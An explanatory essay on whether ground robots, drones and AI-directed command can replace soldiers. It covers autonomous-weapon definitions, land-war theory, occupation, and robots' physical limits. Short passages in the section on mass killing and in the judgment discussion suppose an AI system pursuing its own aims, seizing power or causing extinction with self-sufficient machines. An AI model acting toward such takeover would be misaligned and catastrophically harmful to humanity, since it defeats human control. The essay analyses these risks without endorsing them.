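# Can robots and AI-directed armies replace human soldiers, and when could machines threaten large populations?

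## What replacing a soldier means, and what counts as a threat to populations

Military robots are machines that do part of a soldier's work. Some carry ammunition or a machine gun along the ground, and others fly and drop explosives. Armies increasingly pair them with software that proposes targets or plans. The two main questions are how much of a soldier's work machines can take over and what a force of machines would need before it could kill, rule or wipe out a large population.

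In April 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian losses, and that the Russians in it had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* reports that he did not say which operation he meant. It also reports that in one earlier assault north of Kharkiv that fits the description, people went in afterwards to secure the position.

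If the claim is right, machines have carried out the most dangerous part of an infantry attack at least once, against defenders who gave up. The announcement doesn't specify who held the position the next day, how many people operated the machines, or whether any machine chose its own target.

### The work an army does on land

Killing the enemy is only part of what an army does. Its main tasks on land are these:

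- Finding and killing the enemy.
- Taking ground, which means moving onto a place the enemy occupies and driving out or capturing whoever is there.
- Holding ground, or staying in a place so that the enemy cannot use it, through counter-attacks and bad weather, sometimes for months.
- Supplying and repairing: bringing up ammunition, fuel, batteries and food, carrying back the wounded, mending what breaks.
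- Governing civilians, from checkpoints and house searches to keeping a town's water running.
- Deciding where to fight, what to risk and when to stop.

A machine may replace people in one of these tasks and be useless in another. For example, a drone that can kill a village's defenders may still be unable to question a driver at a roadblock.

The US Army's current priorities are uneven in the same way. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding by fiscal year 2028 of autonomous fires (artillery and missiles), combat vehicles, resupply boats, machines that breach obstacles, and systems for reconnaissance and finding targets, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. His list covers finding, killing, supplying and part of taking ground. It omits governing civilians, and only the combat vehicles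 have much to do with holding ground. An order to field these machines by 2028 is also weak evidence that they will work by then.

### From remote control to autonomous weapons

Suppose an army wants to cover a road junction with a tracked robot that carries cameras and a machine gun. Under remote control, a person steers the robot and fires the gun over a radio link or a cable. Most ground robots in service work this way. If jamming cuts the radio link, the person can no longer fire the gun.

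Better software can take over the aiming. The operator selects an enemy truck on the screen, and the robot then tracks it and completes the attack even if it loses its link to the operator. The equivalent software on drones, called terminal guidance, steers the drone over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen.

After a further software change, a person no longer chooses each target. The army gives the robot a description of what counts as a target and sends it to the junction, where it fires at whatever fits the description. An operator may watch and call off an attack, or nobody may be watching. In both cases, the robot is now an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

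Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon the most cited. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines such a weapon as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The junction robot counts even under supervision, because its attack goes ahead unless the operator steps in. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the department puts terminal guidance in this class.

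Much depends on what "specific" means. Three trucks beside a particular barn would qualify as a specific group, but trucks in general, or one model of truck, would not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the wording does not settle. A commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets.

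Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that "appropriate" was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions from this review include supervised systems that intercept incoming attacks on bases and crewed vehicles. That exemption covers only systems that target objects, so a junction robot that selects people as targets would need the full review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

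The text may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank analysis. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a hurried revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' judgment. Scholars writing in November 2026 still quoted the 2023 definition.

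A machine's appearance doesn't show how autonomous it is. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon that runs the whole mission while an operator supervises, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends as much on how the army chooses to use it as on its engineering. The same would be true of the junction robot. If its software can already pick out targets, the requirement that a person approve each shot is a rule or a setting that whoever controls the robot can quickly remove.

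### Why the definition remains in dispute

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) divides existing definitions into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. The US government, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all hold versions of the standard view, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without a person's input at the time. Taken literally, this covers missile interceptors and even landmines (the Pentagon exempts mines from its directive by name), so autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Demanding definitions require something closer to a mind. British doctrine of 2017 called systems autonomous only if they were "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose this definition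 to support that statement, and note that it has since softened the definition.

The junction robot would probably not count as autonomous at any setting under the British test of 2017, but under the Pentagon's test it becomes autonomous as soon as it picks its own targets. Whether autonomous weapons have existed for decades or don't exist yet can therefore depend on the definition, even when people agree about what each machine does.

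Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which users add what matters for their purpose: which functions run without a person, whether the targets are people or objects, or whether the weapons work as a swarm. Knowing which functions run without a person is the most useful of these for judging news from the battlefield. For example, a robot that drives itself to a junction and then waits for a human gunner is autonomous only in driving.

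Diplomats have made some progress on the wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026, as a United Nations (2026) transcript confirms. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can, without intervention by its operator, identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft, explicitly included weapons whose target parameters a person had set in advance, as with the junction robot. Lundgren and Wood object that the final wording is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

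The states disagree about what should follow from the definition. In November 2026 they gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

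### Three kinds of replacement

Replacing a soldier can mean moving the soldier away from the front, reducing the number of people a task needs, or removing people altogether. How many people an army can do without is a separate question from how much its machines decide for themselves.

Remote control moves a soldier somewhere safer but still requires one. The machine gunner who would have lain beside the junction now operates a robot from a cellar some distance back, and the robot adds work for a mechanic. In a speech that 404 Media reported, Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months, and he counted each as a life saved. Even if every mission spared someone a dangerous journey, the number of missions doesn't show how many soldiers Ukraine could send home.

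Reducing the number of soldiers requires more autonomy, because one person must handle several machines. If each robot needs a driver and a gunner, ten robots need twenty operators. With software that drives the robots and tracks targets, one operator might approve targets for all ten, provided the requests do not arrive together. Anduril already advertises teams of machines under one operator's command, though this is the company's description of its own product. Such software reduces only the number of operators, and people still have to charge the robots, load them, haul them forward and dig them out of the mud.

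To replace people entirely, machines would have to do every task on the list above, including repair and decision-making. Official plans fall far short of that. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to begin work by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that one of the first deadlines, in December 2026, was for directing the armed services on career fields for robotics. Setting up careers around robots implies that the Pentagon expects to need people for some time.

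### Robot soldiers and AI command

AI command is the use of AI to propose or make the decisions of a military staff, from choosing targets to planning operations. Software can take over some of this work whether the troops are robots or people. An army could have robots in the field and only humans at headquarters, or human infantry sent to a junction because a program ranked it as the top priority.

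*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (Bloomberg, via NDTV) describes a US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

Command also involves more than making decisions. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, it includes leadership, responsibility, authority and accountability. Software can generate a plan without having the authority to carry it out. If officers approve nearly everything the software proposes, there may be little practical difference between proposing a plan and authorizing it. But the difference still matters when someone wants to refuse an order, and it affects who could use a machine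 army to take power.

### Mass killing, seizure of power and extinction

Fighting lawfully is harder than killing indiscriminately. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A robot that cannot tell a farmer from a rifleman is a bad replacement for an infantryman, but that defect would hardly matter to someone who wanted to kill everyone in an area. Machines could therefore become a danger to populations well before they could replace the soldiers who defend them.

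Mass killing here means machines killing a large part of a population, whether a government, an armed group or an AI system directs them. The attacker needs enough weapons, a way to find people and get the weapons to them, and a defence too weak to stop the attack. The attacker does not need to hold ground or govern anyone, and can use up its whole force in the attack. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get autonomous weapons that target people.

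In a seizure of power, people or AI systems use machine forces to take and keep control of a state or the world. It might kill few people. Keeping control is the hard part, since someone has to hold the capital, police the streets and keep the power stations running for years among people who may resist. Human helpers greatly reduce what the machines have to do. A president with a loyal police force may need machines only to carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse.

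Extinction is the death of every human being. An attack that killed nine people in ten would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would leave about 800 million alive, many of them far from any battlefield. To outlast humanity, an AI system would also need machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. A system indifferent to its own survival would not need them to cause extinction.

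These outcomes have different requirements, so each needs its own forecast. Extinction caused by machines would include mass killing, so a predicted year for extinction is also the latest year for mass killing, but it doesn't show how much sooner mass killing might come. A seizure of power could come before either, with little bloodshed, or might never come, even if killing by drone became cheap. A drone that recognises people more reliably brings mass killing closer but does almost nothing to keep a power station running. A robot that could repair the power station would matter far more to whether machines could rule or outlive us.

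## The argument from the theory of land war

Many military theorists expect armies to keep needing people on land, however well their machines shoot. They point out that wars over territory end with someone in control of the ground, that enemies learn to counter each new weapon, that war provides too little of the data AI depends on, and that an occupying army has to deal with civilians. Some of these points concern which machines an army needs rather than whether it needs people.

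### Control of the ground

Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) sets out the case about territory most fully:

1. States fight land wars over territory and the people who live on it, so a side that controls neither has to negotiate from weakness.
2. Control means taking ground, retaking it, clearing it of enemies, holding it, sealing its borders and protecting its population.
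3. Drones can do none of these things.
4. Drones can therefore help an army on the ground but cannot replace it.

The test behind the third premise gives drones little chance. For each of the six tasks, drones must meet two conditions, one of which is always control of the terrain. The article takes control to require a physical presence, which a flying drone lacks, so drones fail all six tasks, even though the article accepts that they could in theory defeat a counter-attack. The test for protecting civilians is also odd, because it counts against drones that they failed to stop attacks such as Russia's on 7 July 2025, which used 728 drones and 12 missiles. More infantry would not have stopped that attack either.

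The article's historical cases are better evidence. In Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944, German defenders hid underground or left during the bombing, came back when it eased, and inflicted heavy losses on the troops who advanced next. In Gaza, Israel had far more drones than Hamas and still had to send soldiers into built-up areas to remove its fighters.

Machines can, however, deny ground to an enemy without occupying it. Along the front in Ukraine, drones detect and strike most things that move in a strip known as the kill zone. According to a mid-2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, the strip is 20 to 50 kilometres deep, and only 10 to 30 infantry typically hold each square kilometre of the front line. Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that the technology currently favours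 defence and "area denial".

Denying ground to the enemy helps a defender more than an attacker. A country that only wants to keep an invader out may need no more than a belt of fields that nobody can cross, but an invader who wants the towns behind it has to get people or machines in and keep them supplied while the defender's drones are overhead.

Denial also doesn't stop every attacker. Zagorodnyuk describes Russian assault groups of a few soldiers who creep forward under cover, and someone has to find the ones who get through. In a 2026 interview on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the analyst Rob Lee said that some Ukrainian brigades keep infantry on the front line for at least three months without relief, which he blamed on a shortage of soldiers and the danger of crossing the kill zone. Commanders would presumably not keep soldiers there that long if drones alone could hold the line.

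The argument has a bigger gap. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in a Small Wars Journal article, holds that controlling territory will always take ground forces, but those forces need not be human, since a tracked robot can also be stationed on a hill. According to the article, ground robots in August 2025 still mostly carried supplies and took no direct part in capturing territory.

In June 2026 New Scientist argued that robots are about to replace infantry as the force that decides wars. The Hoover Institution essay gives some reasons to take this idea seriously. Ground robots don't tire, eat or need medical evacuation. A typical Ukrainian model costs about $24,000, and the manufacturers' association, which has a commercial interest in selling robots, says a brigade could buy 77 of them for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. According to the essay, Ukraine increasingly uses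 armed robots to take and hold ground.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, denies that robots are replacing infantry, because Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings. It also cites a Ukrainian corps commander, Andriy Biletskyi, who thinks ground robots could cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and eventually by up to 80%. Even an 80% cut would leave one infantryman in five, probably doing the jobs robots do worst. If those jobs include clearing the last defenders out of a town, infantry could still decide who wins even as a small part of the army.

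### Adaptation

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, has long argued that force employment, the way armies use their troops and weapons, matters more than the weapons themselves. New weapons are most dangerous to troops who bunch together or move in the open, so troops spread out, take cover and deceive the enemy, and engineers develop countermeasures such as jamming. The weapons then do much less damage in battle than their technical performance suggests, so Biddle concludes that they rarely transform war.

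Biddle tested this on Ukraine in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their initial tanks in the first year and a half of the war. Losses this heavy are not new. Germany lost 113% of its opening stock in 1943 alone, as factories kept replacing destroyed tanks. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He reads this as slow, steady growth. The estimate assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, and it relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of those casualties. If that count is too high, the true rise was even smaller.

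These figures predate the mass use of small explosive drones. According to Zagorodnyuk, drone units are now a fifth of Ukraine's force and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. He sees a revolution because established doctrines, such as massing armour for a breakthrough, no longer give the expected results. Yet the tiny, dispersed assault groups he cites as evidence behave much as Biddle's theory predicts. The two men disagree more about how much has to change before it counts as a revolution than about what soldiers do at the front. Recent support for Biddle also comes from an analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, who credits Ukraine's improved defence partly to drones but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery.

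In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) put more of the blame on the armies. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the western Roman state had collapsed and nobody could train disciplined infantry in large numbers. They argue that drones likewise dominate in Ukraine because Russia could neither manoeuvre nor control the air, and that a better army would move fast enough to overrun the drone crews. A year earlier, they saw drones as the forefront of a military revolution. They concede that their new view is untested, because no large drone-equipped forces have yet fought before either side had dug in.

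Even if Biddle is right, soldiers at the front need not be the ones who adapt. Robots can spread out and hide too. If each side keeps cancelling the other's advantages, the winner may be whoever changes their machines fastest, as Zagorodnyuk concludes. Ukrainian drone units run their own workshops and alter designs within weeks, sometimes days. When a new jammer defeats a robot, the army loses some money, and the next batch can include a fix. At present a person still has to work out why the robot failed, so the need to adapt is a reason to keep people in the army, but not necessarily at the front.

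### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a grey shape under a tree is a truck. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as whether the truck is worth a missile if a family may be asleep next door.

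Machine learning has made prediction easier. As people use more of it, the good data and clear judgment it needs become more valuable. Both are scarce in war, because enemies hide and lie, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that relying on AI will make people more important in war.

They allow for exceptions. If someone can state in advance exactly what to do in each situation, a machine can apply that one act of judgment thousands of times. This also concentrates decisions at the top, since subordinates no longer have to interpret their orders (or get the chance to refuse them). In their earlier paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work as follows:

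| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment that people can define in advance** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: weapons may fire on the wrong people |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, including many past examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly. Of these, only tolerance for error looks fairly easy to meet in war, and a hostage rescue wouldn't meet even that. He also revives an objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable through repairs in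 the field, with programmers flown out to ships by helicopter, and that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. The objection is weaker in a long war like the one in Ukraine, whose engineers have had years of daily failures to learn from.

They have also had a great deal of data. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture. Zagorodnyuk says this has cut the time between spotting a target and striking it to minutes, sometimes seconds, and he calls the visibility near-perfect. The Economist's *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026), however, describes the new transparency as always partial and open to challenge.

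Both descriptions can be right, because the data are much more useful for some questions than for others. Software can learn to spot a truck on a road from thousands of hours of video, but the video contains little information about who is in a cellar or whether a platoon is ready to surrender. On a watched, static front, finding vehicles has probably moved into the top left of the table. This is consistent with Lindsay's theory, since he expects automation wherever a problem stays stable. He also expects enemies to feed the software false data or move the fight somewhere it hasn't been trained for.

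Lindsay's argument doesn't show what more capable AI would be unable to do, because it leaves such systems out. He treats AI as a prediction machine, and in 2023 he dismissed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, as science fiction. Part of judgment is knowing what a commander would want in a situation the commander didn't foresee, and a capable enough AI system might learn this as a good lieutenant does.

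The other part of judgment is the authority to choose the aims. An army can reserve that authority for people however capable its software becomes, but it can also let them lose it. An essay on CSIS's nuclear network warns that machine prediction and human judgment will become harder to tell apart as commanders depend on software to understand events. The whole argument also assumes that the machines serve people. An AI system pursuing its own aims would not need people to choose them.

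Lindsay also makes an argument that holds however intelligent the machines are. War tests how much each side is willing to suffer, and a side doesn't show this by sending robots. Its enemy may therefore attack civilians or prolong the war to find out. This is a good reason to doubt that robot armies would make wars short or bloodless, but a weaker reason to keep human soldiers, because a side whose machines had destroyed the enemy's means of fighting would have little need to prove its resolve.

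### Occupying a village

An occupier has to find enemies hidden among civilians, and needs enough cooperation from those civilians to keep the place running. Both tasks involve dealings with civilians that nobody can fully script. If only people can handle such dealings, occupation requires people. Goldfarb and Lindsay use US general Charles Krulak's phrase "strategic corporal" for the junior soldier whose decision at a roadblock can have political consequences far beyond it.

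An occupier might face a village of 600 people, 12 of them enemy fighters in civilian clothes. The occupier's drones watch both roads and can hit anyone who drives in, so the enemy cannot reinforce the 12. This works as denial, but the fighters are already inside, with food in the cellars and neighbours who may be protecting them or afraid of them.

Suppose the occupier has software that watches how people move and classifies fighters and civilians correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 11 of the 12 fighters and about 29 of the 588 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people on its list would be innocent. More video might make the list more accurate, but the occupier can be sure only if someone knocks on the doors, looks in the cellars and decides which neighbour is lying.

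Then the village's water pump breaks. The mechanic won't repair it unless someone promises that the drones won't attack him, and the woman with the key to the pump house wants her son released first. Software could do some of the negotiating through a loudspeaker, but it could not search a cellar, and people could rely on its promises only if whoever controlled the drones had agreed to keep them. The occupier may still be unable to govern the village a year later, even if it can make the place deadly to enter on the first morning.

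Lindsay expects AI to suit internal repression better than battle, because an established state already has the identity records, cameras and police that give software good data and clear instructions. If the village had always been part of the occupier's own country, a list of residents and their phone records might have exposed the 12 fighters without a search. The difficulty of occupation therefore protects people better against foreign conquest by machines than against a ruler who turns machines on his own people.

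Drones also help people resist an occupation. Salinas and LeVay note that guerrillas can hide them around a town, reassemble them and wear down an occupying army at low cost. That makes occupation harder for human troops and gives the occupier a reason to send robots instead.

An attacker who only wanted the villagers dead would face none of these obstacles.

### How long people will be needed

The theory is good at identifying which tasks will be hard to hand over to machines: searching where the enemy hides, governing people who may not cooperate, and choosing what a war is for. In this theory, the difficulty comes from what enemies and civilians do, so better sensors alone won't remove it. But the theory doesn't show when machines could do these tasks, and theorists' remarks about timing have a mixed record. Parnas did not expect another 20 years of research to make the missile defence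 software feasible, and in 2023 Lindsay thought even that was too optimistic about the technology. But the 2025 observation that ground robots took no direct part in capturing territory was out of date within a year.

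## What robots can and cannot physically do

To search one cellar in an occupied village, a robot has to cross the fields outside, stay in contact with its operator, get down the stairs, open the door and keep enough charge to come back. It can fail at any of these steps even if the enemy does nothing. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary on the assault Zelensky announced that April, names three obstacles to robots in infantry combat: broken terrain, control links that an enemy can jam or cut, and the computing a machine needs to drive itself. It predicts that robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. It includes no measurements and little about energy, hands or breakdowns, which hold back humanoid robots in particular.

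### Broken ground

Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, which are simple, cheap and easy to find parts for, but their size and shape limit where they can go. When a tracked robot drives over a trench, it starts to tip once its centre of gravity passes the edge, so its front must already have reached the far side. A robot 1.5 metres long with its weight in the middle can cross a gap of about 75 centimetres. A soldier can jump a wider gap, and can also wade a stream or climb a wall with a pack on.

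Legs are the obvious remedy, especially indoors. In The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS notes that stairwells, ladders and basements are built for human movement. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks Ukraine has shown the value of building quickly and cheaply, and a humanoid is neither quick nor cheap to build.

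Ukraine's choices so far support Sisson's view. Its defence ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot in the first half of 2026, none of them two-legged, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* that Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the British institute RUSI, considers four-legged robots much more likely at the front than humanoids. A four-legged robot balances more easily because it can stand on three feet while lifting the fourth, but it probably couldn't climb a ladder.

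### Radio, cable or autonomy

A robot's remote driver needs live video from it and a way to send commands back. Jamming drowns the radio signal in noise. Ground robots' antennas also sit close to the ground, so earth banks, houses and tree lines block the signal, a problem drones mostly avoid. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, warned in May 2026 that a robot that loses its link drops out of the mission.

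Ukraine has mainly relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service, to keep its ground robots connected to their operators. Because the satellites are overhead, hills between a robot and its operator are less likely to block the signal, and Starlink's rapid switching between frequencies makes it harder to jam. Tollast credits it with making armed ground robots practical but calls it "not impervious". Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it, because Ukrainian drones keep destroying the truck-sized jammers Russia uses now. An army that relies on Starlink can also lose it if the company cuts off access, as it did to Russia's military in February 2026.

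A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed. The robot unrolls it while driving, so it can go only as far as the cable reaches, and shrapnel, a blast or rough ground can cut it. The remaining option is for the robot to drive itself, which removes the need for a link but takes a lot of computing. Putting the computer on board makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while keeping it somewhere safe means the robot needs a link again.

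| Control | Can the enemy jam it? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Yes | Terrain, buildings and weather weaken the signal |
| Satellite | Yes, with more effort | The robot needs a view of the sky, and the provider can end the service |
| Fibre-optic cable | No | The cable has a fixed length and can break |
| Onboard autonomy | Not the driving itself, though jamming can block satellite navigation | Difficult ground, plus the cost and power of the computer |

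An army can let robots drive themselves and still have a person approve each shot. A robot that drives itself doesn't need to send continuous video. When it finds a possible target, it could send a single picture and wait for a yes or no. That takes far less data and can wait for a gap in the jamming, so the radio link would be less of a weakness. This wouldn't help much in a cellar, where the signal may not get through and the decision to shoot may have to be made within a second.

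### Driving where there is no road

RAND compares driving a robot off-road in war with driving the taxis that Waymo has been testing in London without drivers. Driving in London is already very hard, even with traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings. Off the road, the software also has to assess whether the ground will support the robot. Tall grass looks like a wall to a laser scanner, though a robot can drive through it, and a water-filled crater looks like flat ground, though a robot may sink in it. Shelling can also change the terrain and make a recent map wrong. A cautious taxi stops when its software is uncertain, but a robot that does this in combat becomes an easy target.

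Driverless vehicles were already crossing rough ground fairly well in tests years ago. In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that its test vehicles had covered more than 150 miles in Texas in late 2023 with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour. Those vehicles were much larger and more expensive than the robots Ukraine buys, and they were not under fire.

Battlefields are still harder for robots. In April 2026, ground robots in Ukraine were mostly autonomous only in particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen. In September, Noone reported that even machines with the latest vision systems struggled on the churned ground between the armies, although sensors were getting cheaper. Tollast expects Ukraine to "probably crack the problem at scale", but gives no date. The prediction is plausible because thousands of remotely driven robots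 can record the terrain where the software fails.

### Energy for a day

A soldier on hard duty eats about 4,000 kilocalories a day. One kilocalorie is 1.163 watt-hours, so the food contains about 4.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). For comparison, the US company Figure says that its 2025 humanoid, Figure 03, has a 2.3 kWh battery and runs for about five hours on it. To keep that robot working for 24 hours:

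- Its average power is 2.3 kWh ÷ 5 hours = 0.46 kilowatts.
- Over 24 hours it uses 0.46 × 24 ≈ 11 kWh, or 2.4 times the energy in the soldier's food.
- It needs 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 batteries, so five in practice, with four changes.

If mud and a heavy load doubled its consumption, it would need ten batteries and nine changes.

The weight of the batteries is a bigger problem than the amount of energy the robot needs. Lithium-ion packs typically store about 0.2 kWh per kilogram, so the four spare batteries would weigh about 46 kilograms. The soldier's rations weigh about 2 kilograms, and water adds perhaps 5 more. The soldier can also miss several meals and keep working by burning body fat, while the robot stops when its battery is empty.

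A small generator could charge all the batteries on about five litres of diesel a day, so an army wouldn't run short of energy. But the generator would have to run somewhere drones couldn't spot its heat, and a person or another robot would have to carry the batteries across the kill zone.

Holding a position takes much less energy for a tracked robot with a machine gun than for a humanoid robot. While watching a road, the tracked robot can switch off its drive motors and power only its camera and radio, but a standing humanoid needs its motors just to stay upright.

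The US Army has been asking for more than the robotics industry can build. UA.News' *US Army names five winners of humanoid robot competition*, which relays an October 2026 Defense News report, quotes Robert Griffin of IHMC Robotics, one of the winners. He said some requirements exceeded current robotics, such as a robot that moves at 28 miles per hour, carries 50 pounds and runs for 24 hours without stopping. No soldier could do this either, since 28 miles per hour is about Usain Bolt's top speed. But even a robot that only walked would still have to operate for 24 hours without stopping. Two of the five winners entered batteries rather than robots.

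### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has spent decades building robots, humanoids among them. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay of September 2025, attacks the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure to train robots on video of people working with their hands. His argument runs as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture and prepare the data. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand speech.
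2. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip.
4. Video leaves this information out, so robots can't learn human dexterity from video alone.

His most vivid evidence for the third step is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops a match and can't pick it up, and takes about four times as long, but she does eventually light one. She had also learned the task with a sense of touch, and losing that sense is a different handicap from never having had it.

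One reader raised a similar objection in the comments under the essay, arguing that software could learn the task from other inputs, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he was disputing only the claim that ordinary cameras are enough. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity falls far short of what a factory job needs, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. The hardest comparison for him to answer is with language models. Many experts wrongly thought a machine couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. The reader who raised this comparison conceded that there is no collection of recorded hand movements comparable to the text on the internet.

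Brooks predicts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Some newer results count against his prediction. In November 2025 the US company Physical Intelligence reported that its camera-guided arms, with simple two-finger grippers, had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results show that robots can do useful work without human-like hands, but they don't show general dexterity, because the developer ran the tests itself and covered only a few practised tasks.

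Hardware also limits robot hands. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Touch sensors are improving. A group at MIT has attached a robot hand to a glove so that a person can guide the robot's fingers while the system records what they touch. Another winner of the US Army's contest, Ras Labs, makes fingertip sensors for handling fragile objects.

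Brooks is arguing against robots that could take over any human job, but armies need less than that for many tasks. A machine gun on a motorised mount, for example, can fire without a hand to pull the trigger. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, estimates that robots trained by demonstration work to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is precise enough to lift an ammunition box but far too imprecise to thread a bolt. Clearing a jammed gun, bandaging a wound and feeling behind the shelves in a cellar all need better hands.

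### Falls, faults and repair

Humanoid robots can fall hard enough to endanger people nearby. Human legs are springy and recover some energy from each step, while most humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to correct every wobble. When a correction fails, the legs swing freely with the energy the motors supplied. Larger robots are more dangerous because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, but soldiers sharing a trench with one could not keep that distance.

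Every joint is also another part that can break. The Phantom MK-1, a humanoid built for military use, has about 20 motors. If each motor had a 99% chance of lasting a day in the field (an invented figure), the chance that all 20 lasted the day would be 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the chance that they all lasted a week would be 24%. A tracked robot with two drive motors of the same quality would have an 87% chance of lasting the week. This is why a design with few moving parts suits a battlefield, where shells and mud can damage machines.

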